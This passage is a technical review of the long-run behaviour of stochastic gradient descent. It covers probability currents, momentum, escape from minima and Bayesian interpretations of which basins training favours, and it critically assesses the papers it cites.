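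The test on the language model with 6.6 million weights covered only 20 sharp directions, so it provides no evidence about flat ones. The variance in these sharp directions leveled off within about ten steps at the lowest learning rate. Their curvatures ranged only from 46.5 to 55.8, which is too narrow a range to show that the final variance is independent of curvature. The model was also poorly trained, with a validation loss of 6.63, equivalent to guessing among about 760 equally likely tokens.

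These experiments drew batches with replacement. When Ignashin and colleagues repeated the MNIST runs without replacement, the variance fell sharply. At fixed weights, the minibatch gradient errors in a reshuffled epoch cancel. Any lasting diffusion along a flat direction in ordinary training must therefore come from gradients that change as the weights move, and it should be much slower than the formula above suggests.

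### Memory of the starting point in linear regression

Linear regression with more weights than examples has exactly flat directions. In *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation–Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization*, Li and Goldenfeld (2026) studied this case with N examples, d weights, Gaussian inputs, and labels from a fixed linear teacher plus noise of variance σ². Each step includes each example with a fixed probability, and there is no weight decay. They solved the training dynamics in the limit of large N and d and small η, and checked the predicted errors in simulations with N = 1,000 and 10,000.

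Li and Goldenfeld examine the classical theorem from physics, which is different from Yaida's relations. It states that how a system in equilibrium recovers from a small push is determined by how its spontaneous fluctuations fade. They find that the theorem holds when d is below N and fails when d is above N. When it fails, the weights never fully recover from a push. A fraction 1 − N/d of its effect remains permanently, because the data constrain only N of the d directions and the part of the push in the other directions does not fade.

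By the same mechanism the weights remember where they started. Writing f for 1 − N/d, and s for the average squared difference between an initial weight and the teacher's, the final error on new data is

fs + σ²/f

The second term diverges at d = N, the interpolation threshold, where the model can only just fit every example. Li and Goldenfeld attribute good performance beyond the threshold to the memory, because it limits how much noise the model can fit. But the memory also preserves the initial error. With s = σ² = 1, the error is 2.5 at d = 2N and falls towards 2, the untrained model's error, as d grows. Training does help when there is less label noise. At σ² = 0.1, the error reaches a minimum of 0.63 near d = 1.5N, compared with 1.1 before training.

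Training can still be stationary in Yaida's sense when the classical theorem fails. Above the threshold, the model fits every example, the minibatch gradients vanish and the weights stop. Each such endpoint is a stationary state, and both of Yaida's relations hold there because every term is zero. Ergodicity fails, meaning that even a long run depends on its starting point. The result also does not concern the fluctuations that Yaida's relations measure, since at vanishing η and without weight decay, minibatch sampling only slows training down.

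## Circulating motion in the stationary state

A stationary distribution determines how often the weights visit each region, but not the order of the visits. Probability can circulate steadily through weight space while the density at every point stays the same. It does so in the SDE for SGD unless the gradient noise is aligned with the curvature of the loss. This has led to claims that trained networks move in loops. Momentum adds another kind of circulation, between the weights and their velocities.

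### Detailed balance

The Fokker–Planck equation moves probability from place to place without creating or destroying any. The flow at each point is the probability current J, with components

Jᵢ = −p ∂ᵢL − (η/2) Σⱼ ∂ⱼ(Cᵢⱼ p)

In a stationary state, equal amounts of probability flow into and out of every region. Detailed balance is stricter and requires the probability flows between every pair of states to cancel, as *Fluctuation relations* (2012) explains. For an SDE, this means that the probability current J is zero everywhere.

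Near a minimum with constant noise covariance C, the stationary density is Gaussian, and its covariance Σ solves HΣ + ΣH = ηC. The current is then

J = (−H + (η/2)CΣ⁻¹) θ p

The probability current vanishes everywhere only if HΣ = (η/2)C. Because C is symmetric, H must then commute with Σ, and therefore with C. Conversely, if HC = CH, then the stationary covariance is Σ = (η/2)H⁻¹C and there is no current. The symmetric matrices H and C commute when they share a full set of eigenvectors.

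Godrèche and Luck (2018), in *Characterising the nonequilibrium stationary states of Ornstein-Uhlenbeck processes*, treat linear SDEs in general and calculate the strength of the circulation. For SGD, the circulation in the plane of the i-th and j-th Hessian eigenvectors depends on

Qᵢⱼ = (η/2) Cᵢⱼ (hᵢ − hⱼ)/(hᵢ + hⱼ)

A current therefore requires two directions with different curvatures and correlated gradient errors. Differences in noise strength between directions are not enough to produce one. *A Theoretical Review of Area Production Rates as Test Statistics* (2024) concludes that almost all linear SDEs violate detailed balance, because a generic pair of matrices does not meet the condition. Trained networks should also violate it, since Zhang and colleagues measured small but non-zero correlations between gradient errors along different Hessian eigenvectors.

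### An example with two weights

For two weights x and y with loss L = ½x² + 2y², the Hessian is H = diag(1, 4). If the gradient noise has variance 1 in each direction and covariance 0.5, the formula Σᵢⱼ = ηCᵢⱼ/(hᵢ + hⱼ) gives variances of 0.5η for x and 0.125η for y, and a covariance of 0.1η.

The effective potential, minus the logarithm of the stationary density, is ½θᵀΣ⁻¹θ up to a constant:

(1/η)(1.19x² − 1.90xy + 4.76y²)

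With uncorrelated noise, the negative log of the stationary density would be (1/η)(x² + 4y²) up to a constant, which is the loss multiplied by 2/η. The correlation tilts the long axis of the density's elliptical contours by about 14° from the x-axis. At x = 1, for example, the loss is lowest at y = 0, but the most likely value of y is 0.2.

Dividing the current by the density gives the velocity at which probability circulates:

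x′ = −0.29x + 1.43y and y′ = −0.36x + 0.29y

At the point (1, 0) this velocity points down and to the left, and at (0, 1) it points mostly to the right, so the circulation is clockwise. This happens because the noise tends to push both weights up or both down. After a push up and to the right, y returns four times as fast as x because its slope is steeper. The weights therefore follow a clockwise path, dropping towards the x-axis first and then sliding back along it. A push down and to the left also produces a clockwise path.

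A full circuit takes 9.6 units of time, or 960 steps at η = 0.01, but the slope erases a displacement in x within about 100 steps and one in y within about 25. The effect of a run's position at any moment therefore fades long before the run could complete a circuit, and the current appears only as a slight average bias in an otherwise random path. The entropy production rate measures how easily one could tell a recording of the weights from the same recording played backwards. Godrèche and Luck's formula gives a rate of 0.6 per unit of time, so after 100 steps the typical odds in favor of the correct direction are only about 1.8 to 1.

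### A free energy with a different potential

Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, drew attention to these currents in deep learning. They assume that the SDE has a unique stationary distribution and define a potential Φ as η/(2B) times the effective potential. They then prove that as training proceeds, the distribution p of the weights steadily lowers the free energy

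F(p) = ⟨Φ⟩ₚ − (η/(2B)) × entropy of p

The first term favors regions of low potential, and the second favors spread-out distributions. Variational inference, a method for approximating Bayesian posteriors, minimizes a quantity of the same form. The ratio η/(2B) acts as a temperature, so a larger learning rate or a smaller batch favors a wider spread.

Up to a constant, F is the temperature times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p to the stationary distribution. This divergence never increases in any Markov process, so the decrease in F is not specific to SGD. The substantive result is that Φ is proportional to L only if the noise has the same strength in every direction and at every point. In small networks of about 20,000 weights on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Chaudhari and Soatto found that the rank of the noise covariance was only 0.3% to 2% of the number of weights, so L cannot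 be the potential for SGD with this noise.

If the noise varies with the weights, the most likely weights are not at a minimum of L. With one weight and noise variance c(θ), the density peaks where L′ = −(η/2)c′, which is on the less noisy side of the minimum. If the curvature is 1, c is close to 1, c′ = 1 and η = 0.1, the peak shifts by 0.05, while the standard deviation of the weight is about 0.22. The shift is proportional to η and the standard deviation to √η, so the shift becomes smaller relative to the standard deviation as η falls. Chaudhari and Soatto expect the shift to be large in deep networks.

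### The claim of limit cycles

Chaudhari and Soatto also conclude that the most likely paths of SGD are closed loops. They split the drift into a part that accounts for the stationary density and a remainder j = J/p. Assuming that j has zero divergence (it neither gathers nor disperses probability), they argue that the weights follow θ′ = j(θ) in loops along contours of Φ.

The argument has three gaps. Stationarity guarantees that J has zero divergence but not that j does, although both do in the linear case. The contours of Φ are closed curves when there are two weights, but with more weights a path can stay on a contour surface without ever returning to its starting point. The equation θ′ = j(θ) also leaves out the noise and the pull towards the minimum, which in the two-weight example disrupt a circuit long before it is complete.

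One of their examples adds a rotating force to the drift from a two-well potential, so that the flow circles the saddle point between the wells. The noise is equal in all directions. The combined drift is not the gradient of any loss, because the rotating part does positive work around every circle centered on the saddle. The example therefore shows that an SDE can have such cycles, but not that SGD can.

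In one experiment, a classifier with 16 hidden units was trained on shrunken MNIST images for 100,000 epochs, and its weights were recorded after each epoch. After the first 1,000 epochs were discarded, the weight changes had low-frequency components and the weights had long-lasting correlations. Loops are one possible explanation, but slow drift or slowly relaxing flat directions would also keep the weights correlated for a long time. Some drift is plausible because the full gradient was still shrinking, by a factor of about three over the run. For plain SGD near a quadratic minimum, currents do not cause oscillations, because correlations over time are sums of decaying exponentials.

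Chaudhari and Soatto suggest that these currents are crucial for good performance on new data, but they do not test this. Huang and Deng report the related argument that currents keep SGD exploring wide valleys. Once the distribution is stationary, a current does not change how much time the weights spend in each region, so it could help only by changing how fast they move around.

### Momentum as mass and friction

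Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021), in *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, derived an explicit potential and current for SGD with momentum. They combined the heavy-ball updates into one equation,

(θₖ₊₁ − θₖ)/η − β(θₖ − θₖ₋₁)/η = −∇L(θₖ) − λθₖ − εₖ

where λ is the weight decay and εₖ the gradient noise. To second order in the step, the first fraction is θ′ + (η/2)θ″ and the second is θ′ − (η/2)θ″. Therefore

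(η/2)(1 + β)θ″ + (1 − β)θ′ = −∇L − λθ + noise

This is the equation of motion of a particle with mass (η/2)(1 + β) and friction 1 − β, moving under random forces on the landscape L + (λ/2)‖θ‖². Even plain SGD, where β = 0, has a small mass of η/2.

For linear regression the equation can be solved exactly. Along each Hessian eigenvector, the average path is that of a damped spring, with damping ratio

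ζ = (1 − β)/√(2η(1 + β)(h + λ))

The path oscillates if ζ < 1. With β = 0.9, η = 0.0001 and negligible weight decay, this happens in directions with curvature above about 26. Raising β to 0.99 lowers that threshold to about 0.25. In linear regression on CIFAR-10, the predicted path along the sharpest direction almost exactly matched the observed one.

Kunin and colleagues find the stationary distribution by assuming that C is constant and commutes with H. The variance of the weights along an eigenvector is then ηc/(2(1 − β)(h + λ)), and the variance of the velocity (the step divided by η) is c/(1 − β²). The weight variance lacks the finite-step factor 2/(2 − ηh/(1 + β)) in Liu and colleagues' exact formula. Adding mass therefore does not correct the stationary spread for finite steps, though the error is negligible at the small learning rates in Kunin and colleagues' main experiments.

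If C = aH, the variance becomes

(ηa/(2(1 − β))) · h/(h + λ)

The stationary variance of the weights is nearly the same in every direction where the curvature is much larger than the weight decay, so the effective potential rises equally in all these directions, as it does without momentum. Kunin and colleagues call this potential a modified loss, but it describes the long-run distribution and is not the modified loss of backward error analysis. The variance of the velocity, by contrast, is proportional to the curvature h, so the weights move faster in sharper directions.

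### Tests on ImageNet networks

Kunin and colleagues took five convolutional networks already trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, and trained them for ten more epochs at the final learning rates of the original training. The networks were VGG-16 with and without batch normalization, VGG-11 with batch normalization, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34. Performance had converged, but the weights kept moving. The squared length of each step stayed roughly constant, and the squared distance from the starting point kept growing.

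To test the isotropy prediction, they trained ResNet-18 for five more epochs and tracked its weights along the first and thirtieth sharpest Hessian eigenvectors, whose curvatures differed about sixfold. The path was about equally wide in both directions. If the noise had been equally strong in both, the path would have been about 2.4 times wider in the flatter direction. If the variance of the weights had grown as the square of the curvature, as Feng and Tu measured in a small network, the path would have been six times wider in the sharper direction.

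However, the picture cannot show that C is exactly proportional to H. If the noise variance were proportional to h^1.2, the widths would differ by a factor of only 1.2, which would be hard to see in one noisy run. Both directions were also among the thirty sharpest, and Kühn and Rosenow predict equal variances only above a crossover curvature.

The step length allowed a more precise test. The theory predicts

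⟨‖θₖ₊₁ − θₖ‖²⟩ = η² Tr C/(1 − β²)

Kunin and colleagues estimated the noise strength from a single ResNet-18 run and used it to predict the step length at other settings. They varied the batch size from 32 to 1,024, the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.001 and β from 0.8 to 0.99, one at a time. The predictions matched the measurements, which they take as strong evidence that the network stayed in the same quadratic basin.

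The formula holds for any shape of loss if the errors of the past gradients that make up each step are independent and much larger than the full gradient, because their weighted variances then add up to Tr C · (1 + β² + β⁴ + …). The match therefore supports a constant total noise, but it does not test whether C is proportional to H.

### How far the weights travel

The distance covered over many steps also depends on how successive steps relate to one another. Independent steps make the average squared displacement grow in proportion to the number of steps k, whereas in anomalous diffusion it grows like k^c with c different from 1. If steps tend to continue in the same direction, c is above 1, and if they tend to cancel, c is below 1. Kunin and colleagues express this as

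⟨‖θₖ − θ₀‖²⟩ = (η²/(1 − β²)) [k Tr C + 2 Σⱼ (k − j) Σₗ cₗRₗ(j)]

where j runs from 1 to k, and cₗ is the noise variance along the l-th Hessian eigenvector. Rₗ(j) is the correlation between the velocity in that direction at one step and j steps later.

They found that the measured squared displacement followed a power law, with a smaller exponent at larger learning rates. They attribute this to a lower damping ratio at higher η, which makes the velocities reverse more often so that successive movements cancel. They describe this as slower travel, but the smaller exponent means only that distance grows as a smaller power of k. In a direction without oscillations, their formula gives a larger displacement at a higher learning rate for any given number of steps.

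The power law also cannot continue indefinitely in a stationary state. In a direction with positive curvature, the average squared displacement levels off at twice the stationary variance. A higher learning rate makes it level off sooner, after roughly (1 − β)/(ηh) steps, which would also reduce the exponent measured over a fixed number of steps. Continued growth must come from directions that have not yet settled, and an exponent that stays above 1 would suggest a steady drift. Kunin and colleagues found that the exponent increased by smaller and smaller amounts as the recording got longer, and suggested that several power laws might be mixed. Settled sharp directions combined with still-spreading flat ones could produce the same pattern.

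The effect of batch size is harder to explain. Batch size does not affect the damping ratio, and in the formula it only multiplies the displacement by a constant, yet the measured exponent varied with it in no consistent direction. The experimental design could explain part of this variation, because the exponent depends on the number of steps. Each run lasted two epochs, so the smallest batch size had 32 times as many steps as the largest.

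### Closed loops or endless paths

In the theory of Kunin and colleagues, the current circulates between each weight direction and its velocity at a frequency proportional to √(h + λ), where h is the curvature and λ the weight decay. The combined path closes only if the ratios of these frequencies are rational. With negligible weight decay, curvatures of 1 and 4 give frequencies in the ratio 1:2, so the path returns to its start after one turn of the slower oscillation. A sixfold difference in curvature gives a ratio of √6, which is irrational, so the path never closes. Real networks have many curvatures with no simple ratios between them, so Kunin and colleagues expect space-filling curves, which eventually pass arbitrarily close to every point of the surface they move on, rather than the limit cycles that Chaudhari and Soatto proposed.

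Both pictures show only the current, so neither describes the path of an actual run. With β = 0.9, friction damps an oscillation within about 19 steps, whereas one turn of the current takes about 60 steps at η = 0.0001 and a curvature of 100.

When Kunin and colleagues plotted weight against velocity for ResNet-18 along the same two eigenvectors, they saw noisy clockwise rotations at different rates. The rates are more informative than the direction, which is not evidence for the theory because a weight always increases when its velocity is positive. Benincasa, Du and colleagues explain in *Stochastic thermodynamics and predictability of Ornstein–Uhlenbeck processes* (2026) why such rotation does not show that a process is irreversible. Playing a recording backwards reverses velocities but not positions, and the condition for detailed balance has to take this into account. A swinging pendulum,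 for example, looks the same in both directions. By this broader condition, the model of Kunin and colleagues satisfies detailed balance when C commutes with H, even though its current is not zero.

The assumption that C and H commute also rules out currents among the weights themselves, like the one in the two-weight example, so the theory cannot show whether real networks have them. The theory also assumes a quadratic loss with no negative curvature, although Kunin and colleagues acknowledge that Hessians often have negative eigenvalues even at the end of training. They exclude directions with zero curvature as well, so their stationary distribution does not cover movement along a manifold of minima.

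## How noise chooses between separate minima

Around one minimum, noise and curvature determine how widely the weights spread. If the loss has several separate minima, noise can also carry the weights over the barriers between them. The long-run distribution gives each basin (the set of points from which gradient flow leads to a particular minimum) a share of the probability. These shares depend strongly on how the noise varies with the weights, and a real run may be far too short for the probabilities to settle to them.

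### The Gibbs distribution and its temperature

Suppose the noise has the same variance c in every direction and at every point. The SDE then has no probability current, and its stationary density is

p(θ) ∝ exp(−L(θ)/T), with T = ηc/2

This is the Gibbs distribution, which in physics describes particles in equilibrium at temperature T. If the gradient of a single example has variance σ² in each direction, then c = σ²/B and T = ησ²/(2B).

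Integrating the density over two basins A and B, with the loss approximated as quadratic in each, gives

P_A/P_B = √(det H_B/det H_A) · exp((L_B − L_A)/T)

The exponential favors the deeper basin and the determinants favor the flatter one. At a higher temperature, depth matters less, so flatness matters relatively more. *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD* (Jastrzębski, Kenton et al., 2017) derives this ratio, but its printed exponent is a quarter of the value its SDE implies.

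Jastrzębski et al. trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and got nearly the same learning curve with learning rate η = 0.001 and batch size B = 128 as with η = 0.005 and B = 640. They also trained four-layer networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, with learning rates from 0.005 to 0.1 and batch sizes from 25 to 1,000. As η/B rose, the largest Hessian eigenvalue at the end of training fell and validation accuracy improved. These results support η/B as a control variable but do not show that the weights follow a Gibbs distribution. The fall in curvature may also partly reflect longer weight vectors. The Fashion-MNIST networks used batch normalization, so lengthening the weight vectors lowers the curvature without changing the function, and larger learning rates tend to lengthen them. In numerical tests, Luo and Wang (2020), in *How Many Factors Influence Minima in SGD?*,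 found that a relation including the Hessian as a fourth factor held, while the three-factor relation may fail outside its special case.

Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, reached the same ratio from Bayesian statistics. The evidence for a model is the probability it gives the training data, averaged over the prior. Near a minimum θ* with Hessian eigenvalues hᵢ and weight decay λ, its logarithm is roughly

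−N L(θ*) − ½ Σ log(hᵢ/λ)

The evidence therefore increases with both the depth and the flatness of a minimum. Rescaling the weights doesn't change it, because hᵢ and λ change by the same factor, which cancels. Smith and Le proposed that gradients pull SGD towards deep minima and noise pushes it towards broad ones, so an intermediate batch size should work best. They trained a network with 800 hidden units on 1,000 MNIST images and found that test accuracy did peak at an intermediate batch size. The best batch size grew in proportion to the learning rate over two orders of magnitude, and in proportion to the training set size above about 20,000 examples. *The Effect of Network Width on Stochastic Gradient Descent and Generalization* (2019) cautions that the analysis fails at large learning rates and with batch normalization, which makes each example's gradient depend on the rest of its batch.

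### Two basins of equal depth

In a simple example with one weight, two minima have the same loss but curvatures 1 and 4, and a barrier of height ΔL separates them. Under constant noise, the flat basin has √(4/1) = 2 times the probability of the sharp one at any low temperature.

Now let the noise variance c be a times the curvature, so that c is a in the flat basin and 4a in the sharp one, and switches at the top of the barrier. When the probability current is zero, (η/2)(cp)′ = −pL′. The product cp falls by a factor of exp(2ΔL/(ηc)) from either minimum to the top of the barrier, where it is continuous. If 2ΔL/(ηa) = 8, this factor is e⁸ in the flat basin and e² in the sharp one, so cp is e⁶ ≈ 403 times larger at the flat minimum. Because c is four times smaller there, the density p is about 1,600 times larger. The weights have the same variance in both basins, ηc/(2h) = ηa/2, so the flat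 basin also holds about 1,600 times the probability of the sharp one.

Halving η raises this ratio to about 650,000, while the ratio under constant noise stays at 2. With curvature-dependent noise, a lower temperature therefore strengthens the long-run bias toward flatter minima. In experiments, however, higher η/B is associated with flatter minima. These results are compatible if runs at low η/B are too short to reach their long-run distribution.

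### Escape rates

The same preference appears in the mean time SGD takes to leave a basin. With two basins, SGD crosses equally often in each direction over the long run, so the fraction of time it spends in each basin is proportional to that basin's mean escape time.

The alignment between noise and curvature affects how easily the weights start to climb out of a minimum. One step from the minimum raises the loss by (η²/2)Tr(HC) on average. Suppose that, of 1,000 directions, one has curvature 100 and the rest have none, and that the total noise variance is 1. Tr(HC) is 100 if all the noise lies along the curved direction, and 0.1 if it is spread evenly. In *The Anisotropic Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2018) based an indicator of escape efficiency on this alignment and derived two conditions under which uneven noise escapes more efficiently than isotropic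 noise. Their framework assumes only that the noise averages to zero. Alignment alone does not determine how long a crossing takes.

Xie and colleagues calculated that time under the assumption C = H/B, with absolute values where the curvature is negative:

τ = (2π/|h_b|) · exp[(2BΔL/η)(s/h_a + (1 − s)/|h_b|)]

Here h_a is the curvature at the minimum along the escape direction, h_b is the negative curvature at the saddle, and s is the fraction of the climb over which the minimum sets the noise strength. The derivation also assumes that the loss is quadratic near both points, that the noise is weak, that the weights settle within the basin before leaving, and that one path dominates. In the two-basin example, if s is the same on both sides, the ratio of escape times is e^(6s), which is about 403 for s near 1 and 20 for s = ½. The formula lacks the extra factor of 4 because its derivation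 treats the change in noise strength differently.

To test the formula, Xie and colleagues simulated 100 escapes per setting, for a standard 10-dimensional test function and for small networks on four datasets. The logarithm of the escape time grew in proportion to B, 1/η and 1/k, where k is the sharpness. To vary the sharpness, they multiplied every weight by √k inside the loss. For plain SGD, this is equivalent to keeping the original loss and multiplying the learning rate by k. The sharpness test therefore repeats the learning-rate test and does not compare different minima of one network.

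To let the noise grow with the loss, Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021), in *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, replaced C = H/B with C = (2L/B)H for squared error, with H fixed at its value at the minimum. In one dimension with curvature h, the stationary density is then proportional to L^−(1 + B/(ηh)), a power of the loss instead of an exponential. The escape rate from a minimum θ* over a saddle θˢ is proportional to

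[L(θˢ)/L(θ*)]^−(B/(ηh) + 1 − n/2)

where n is the number of directions with appreciable curvature. Escape depends on the ratio of the losses, not their difference. With B/(ηh) = 10 and n = 1, climbing from a loss of 0.1 to 0.2 contributes a factor of about 1,400 to the escape time. Climbing from 0.01 to 0.11, a barrier of the same height, contributes about 90 billion.

Mori and colleagues assume that an example's loss is uncorrelated with the size and direction of its output gradient, that the sharp eigenvectors stay fixed within a basin, and that SGD moves only along them. They conclude that a minimum is unstable if its n exceeds 2(B/(ηh) + 1), which is 22 in this example. However, they derived the formula in the limit η/B → 0, where this threshold goes to infinity, so the predicted instability is an extrapolation.

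### The long-run distribution of discrete SGD

These escape formulas come from the SDE, and the theorems showing that the SDE approximates SGD do not cover SGD's long-run behavior. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024) therefore worked directly with the discrete updates in *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?*, using large deviations theory, which estimates the probabilities of rare events.

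In this theory, every path through weight space has an action S, and SGD follows the path with probability roughly exp(−S/η). For Gaussian noise of variance c in each direction, S is the integral of ‖θ′ + ∇L‖²/(2c) over time. S is zero for a path that follows the gradient flow downhill, because θ′ = −∇L. For the same path in reverse, S is 2/c times the increase in loss.

With more than two minima, the weights may reach a basin through several others. Azizian and colleagues treat each connected set of critical points as a node in a network and define the energy Eᵢ of set i as the lowest total cost of a tree of transitions that leads from every other node to i. They prove that for small η, the long-run probability that SGD is near set i is roughly proportional to exp(−Eᵢ/η). Every saddle or maximum is exponentially less likely than some minimum. For Gaussian noise of constant variance c, Eᵢ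 is 2Lᵢ/c plus a constant, as in the Gibbs distribution. The theorem is accurate only to leading exponential order, so in the two-basin example it captures the factor e⁶ from curvature-dependent noise but not the factor of 2 under constant noise.

The energies depend on the shape of the noise distribution as well as its covariance. Suppose the loss has constant slope g and the gradient noise is +σ or −σ with equal probability. The energy then rises by q per unit of distance climbed, where q solves log cosh(qσ) = qg. At g = σ/2, q is 22% higher than for Gaussian noise, so a barrier with an exponent of 8 under Gaussian noise has an exponent of about 9.8 under this noise. If g exceeds σ, SGD cannot climb at all. SGD's long-run distribution can therefore differ from the Gibbs distribution by an exponentially large factor even as η goes to zero.

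Azizian and colleagues assume that noise can carry SGD across every barrier between minima, and that the noise has positive variance in every direction at every point. Minibatch noise from N examples has a covariance of rank at most N − 1, so the second assumption fails for a network with at least N weights unless training adds other noise. When the noise variance is proportional to the loss, they find that the flatness of a minimum affects the energies more than its depth, which affects them only logarithmically, so the deepest minimum is not always the most likely one.

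### Noise that vanishes at zero loss

Wojtowytsch (2021), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Noise of Machine Learning Type Part II*, studied a simplified SDE in which C = kL·I for a constant k, so the noise vanishes at zero loss, and the global minima form a manifold. The density that makes the current zero is proportional to L^−(1 + 2/(ηk)), which is infinite on the manifold. If the loss curves upwards in n directions away from the manifold, the total probability near it is finite only when

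η > 4/(k(n − 2))

With k = 1 and n = 42, the threshold is 0.1. When η is above the threshold, SGD has a spread-out stationary distribution if the loss also grows fast enough far away. As η falls to the threshold, the distribution collapses onto the manifold, and below the threshold every stationary distribution lies entirely on it. Wojtowytsch expects that when the noise is weak, the long-run outcome depends on the starting point, because SGD stays in the basin where it first gets close to zero loss.

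He also reports that flatness affects the collapsed distribution differently than it does under constant noise. For a loss with curvatures h₁ and h₂ in two directions, he gives a density of 1/agm(h₁, h₂), where agm is the arithmetic–geometric mean, instead of 1/√(h₁h₂). This result is hard to reconcile with the density above. Near the threshold, that density approaches L^(−n/2), and the average of L^(−n/2) over all directions from a minimum is the reciprocal square root of the product of the curvatures, the same as for constant noise. The model's noise is also isotropic, unlike minibatch noise.

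### Whether training has time to cross

Suppose the noise is constant, the curvatures at the minimum and the barrier top are 1 and −1, and the barrier exponent 2ΔL/(ηc) is 8 at η = 0.1. The mean escape time is then 2πe⁸ in the SDE's time units, or about 190,000 steps. Halving η to 0.05 doubles the exponent and raises the escape time to about 1.1 billion steps.

Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025), in *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes*, proved that the mean time to reach the global minimum grows like exp(E/η), where E depends on the worst trap SGD may enter on the way. They illustrated this on a two-dimensional loss with three minima, starting 500 runs near the middle one for each learning rate η. Some runs first fell into the minimum on the side away from the global one, and the barrier they then had to climb determined the average time.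 The logarithm of the measured time was nearly linear in 1/η, with the predicted slope.

Training can favor flat minima without reaching its long-run distribution. In the two-basin example with curvature-dependent noise, the exponent is 2 for leaving the sharp basin and 8 for leaving the flat one, so a run can easily move to the flat basin and never return. At a tenth of the learning rate, the exponents are 20 and 80, and a run would probably stay in the basin where it started. Xie and colleagues explain the poor results of large-batch training in this way, and note that compensating would take exponentially longer training, which is usually impractical.

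Decaying the learning rate can reduce the number of steps SGD needs to find the global minimum. Ozgul, Herman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Decay Can Exponentially Accelerate SGD for Global Optimization*, studied losses that, after a rotation, are sums of functions of a few weights each. With Gaussian noise of unit variance in each of d directions, SGD's average excess loss is about ηd/4, so getting within ε of the minimum requires η of order ε/d. They proved that at any such fixed rate, the expected number of steps grows exponentially with d for some of these losses. A suitable decaying schedule needs a number of steps only polynomial in d and 1/ε, and succeeds with probability at least ⅔. The weights cross barriers easily while the rate is high, and each later phase starts from a distribution already close to the stationary one for its own rate.

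The proof for the decaying schedule first treats the Langevin diffusion, the SDE with isotropic noise, whose stationary distribution is exactly Gibbs. SGD takes finite steps, so its stationary distribution differs from Gibbs. Ozgul and colleagues need an additional assumption, which they call spectral transfer, to show that this difference vanishes at the final learning rate. The result also doesn't cover minibatch noise, and no schedule can work quickly for every loss because global optimization is NP-hard in general.

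### Bayesian readings of basin choice

With a flat prior, the posterior is proportional to exp(−N L). The Gibbs distribution for constant noise is this posterior raised to the power 2B/(Nησ²), known as a tempered posterior. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) uses this interpretation, which it obtains by replacing the noise covariance with a constant. In the two-basin example, the same replacement changes the ratio between the basins from 1,600 to 2, so the conclusion depends heavily on assuming constant noise. Mandt and colleagues compared SGD with the posterior only within a single basin.

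Singular learning theory extends Bayesian analysis to minima where some curvatures are zero. It measures flatness by the learning coefficient ν, defined so that the volume of weights with loss within ε of the minimum shrinks as ε^ν. In one dimension ν is ½ for a quadratic minimum and ¼ for a quartic one. If both have the same loss, the posterior gives the quartic one more weight by a factor of about N^¼ for N examples, which is 10 when N is 10,000. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) notes that exact Bayesian inference is infeasible in practice, and studies whether the local search of SGD or Langevin dynamics has the same bias. *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells* (2026) relates the same volumes to crossing times under constant noise.

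Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) argue in *Almost Bayesian* that SGD follows a posterior tempered by how accessible each region is. They observed that late in training the weights spread more slowly than in ordinary diffusion, and modelled this as diffusion through a porous material. If a local steady state exists, its density is proportional to exp(−L/D), where D = ξ^(2 − 2ν/d_s), ξ is the length scale of the measurement, and d_s is the spectral dimension, which describes how fast SGD spreads into new weight settings. The theory assumes large batches and a single diffusion coefficient for all directions.

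Hennick and De Baerdemacker tested this by training many copies of a small network on points arranged in two interlocking crescents. They approximated the posterior with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds Gaussian noise to each SGD step, and grouped the solutions into clusters. SGD favored one cluster more than the posterior did, but after tempering the two distributions almost agreed, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.009. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because they chose ξ by comparing the theory with the same kind of SGD results. Their steady-state formula also holds only within a region where D is roughly constant, so it does not determine what share of solutions falls in each cluster when the clusters have different ν. Those shares may reflect where the runs started.

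### Noise added on purpose

Unlike the noise in ordinary SGD, the noise injected in SGLD has the same strength everywhere, including at zero loss. Xie and colleagues found that with such noise the escape time depends on curvature only polynomially, not exponentially, as in the two-basin ratio of 2.

Liang and colleagues studied injected noise with weight decay in two-layer networks of rectified linear units, in the limit of infinite width. They describe the network by the distribution ρ of its hidden units' weights. In this limit, ρ converges to a single stationary distribution, regardless of how training starts:

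ρ*(θ) ∝ exp(−Ψ(θ; ρ*)/T)

Here Ψ is the potential for one unit's weights θ when the other units follow ρ*. The density ρ* appears on both sides, so the formula is a condition it must satisfy. As the temperature T goes to zero, the units' input weights and biases align along at most 2P − 1 directions, where P is the number of ways a hyperplane can divide the training inputs into two groups. An infinitely wide network therefore behaves like one of finite width.

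Minibatch noise plays no part in this result because its total variance over a fixed training time shrinks in proportion to the step size, which goes to zero in the limit, while the variance of the injected noise does not shrink. The theorem takes the limits of infinite width and vanishing step size before the limit of infinite time, so it does not determine how long a finite network would need to reach the stationary distribution.

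## Drift along connected sets of minima

Crossing a barrier between separate minima takes a number of steps that grows exponentially as the learning rate η falls. If the minima form a connected manifold, the weights can move from one to another without crossing a barrier. Gradient noise causes a slow drift along the manifold, on a time scale of 1/η² steps. When the noise comes from random errors in the labels, the drift leads towards flatter minima.

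### How fluctuations cause a drift

Gradient noise makes the weights bounce around a manifold of minima, and this bouncing moves them along the manifold towards wider regions. A ball bouncing between the walls of a level-floored valley moves in the same way. If the walls are steeper towards one end, each bounce pushes the ball slightly towards the other, wider end.

Let δ be the displacement of the weights from a nearby point on the manifold. In a direction t along the manifold, the slope of the loss is, to second order,

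∂ₜL ≈ (Hδ)ₜ + ½ δᵀ(∂ₜH)δ

The first term is zero because the loss has no curvature along the manifold. The second term is not zero if the curvature of the walls changes along the manifold. The weights jitter across the valley with covariance Σ, and averaging over this jitter gives a force along t of

−½ Tr(Σ ∂ₜH)

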